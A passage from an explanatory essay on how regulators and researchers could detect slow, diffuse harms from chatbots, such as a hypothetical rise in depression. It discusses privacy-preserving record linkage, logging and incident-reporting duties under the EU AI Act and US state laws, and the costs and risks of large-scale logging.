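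Counting users who became depressed requires linking the provider's records to medical records, and adding noise to the published count doesn't protect people during that step. If investigators need only the number of people on both lists, they can get it using cryptography. The provider encrypts its list of heavy users with a secret key, and a hospital encrypts its list of patients with another. They exchange lists, and each encrypts the other's list with its own key. The hospital shuffles the provider's list before returning it. If the encryption method gives the same result whichever key is applied first, anyone on both lists ends up with the same code. The provider can then count the matching codes without learning whose they are.

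Dealing with confounding requires details such as each person's age, income and earlier illnesses, which a count of matches doesn't provide. Secure research facilities, which several countries already run for health and tax data, are better suited to this analysis. Researchers work with a linked file without names on the facility's own computers, and staff check every result before it leaves. Differential privacy is more useful for routine monitoring, and secure facilities are more useful for finding out whether a signal is real.

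### Would anyone have to report the depression?

The main logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help an authority decide who gets benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers must also monitor how the system works. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life under Article 72, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, under Article 73.

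Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postpones most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

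Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they appear to have kept their original date. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in Chapter III, so the two articles will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Even then, nobody would have to report the depression under Article 73, because a general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk. If it did, the provider would have to report only after finding a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious harm to someone's health. The chatbot causes one in 21 of its users' cases, so no individual case would meet that standard. Nobody would have to report the queue at the benefits office either, because an assistant that residents use to write claims isn't high-risk, although an AI system that the office uses to decide them is.

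The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, comes closer. Developers of the most capable models can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but signatories are also expected to consider risks to public health and to society as a whole. They must monitor their models after release and report serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. If a provider's own study linked its chatbot to depression, the provider might therefore have to report the finding, but it would have nothing to report if it never ran the study. The Omnibus may at least strengthen enforcement, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger role for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

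California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include injuries from a loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 50,000 cases of depression far exceed the 50-person threshold, but they come from millions of separate conversations, so no developer would have to report them.

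New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach with a 72-hour deadline and would miss the depression for the same reason. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call the Act an important step but criticise its reach. It identifies the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them, but an agent's risk also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it works. Developers of open models often can't see what happens to them after download. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, common standards for incidents, and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

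Reports from the whole supply chain would help with slow harms, because a deployer such as a hospital or a bank sees outcomes that a model's developer never does. But someone has to recognise an incident before reporting it. In the depression case, a duty to publish regular counts would be more useful. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, is a small example. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If providers also published the number of users by age group and region, health agencies could compare those figures with diagnoses without waiting for anyone to suspect a chatbot.

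### Objections to large-scale logging

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and if a company keeps those conversations, others can demand them. From May to September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. Police or a divorce lawyer might similarly seek logs that a provider kept to study depression.

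Investigators of slow harms need counts across millions of people and rarely need names or the text of conversations. Much of the monitoring could use coded fields and totals with noise added, with the raw text deleted early. These safeguards don't fully answer the objection to logging, because someone who fears being logged may stop asking for help with suicidal thoughts, even if nobody would have read the conversation. Lawmakers could exempt such conversations from compulsory logging and leave researchers to study them with volunteers.

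The cost of logging and other duties falls hardest on small firms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that compliance with the Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At the upper estimate, a firm with 1,000 customers would pay about €40 per customer, and one with 10 million would pay less than half a cent. Duties could therefore increase with how much a system is used. Small deployers might together cause a large harm, but the few providers whose models they use could count most of the activity.

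Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sharing data with more organisations also gives attackers more targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and had tried to reach internal data in May, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But detecting slow harm mostly requires usage counts, model versions and error rates, which reveal little about how to train a model. Where those figures are commercially sensitive, a regulator could receive them in confidence and publish them after a delay, or the provider could keep the data and run the regulator's queries on it.

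More monitoring also means more false alarms, and a government may respond to one with a bad rule. Even a real signal can lead to an overreaction. In October 1995 the UK's drug safety committee warned that certain contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The extra risk was about one case a year for every 10,000 women, and pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pills. Many women stopped taking the pills, and the number of abortions in England and Wales rose by more than 13,000 the following year, after several years of decline.

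The UK committee would probably have done less damage if it had announced the absolute risk as prominently as the doubling of risk. An AI regulator could also commit in advance to respond to an alarm in stages, starting with checks of the data and negative controls, then a study, and only then a rule with an expiry date. Legislators already make rules about chatbots after a few shocking stories, and without systematic monitoring they have no good way to tell whether those stories represent three cases or 50,000.
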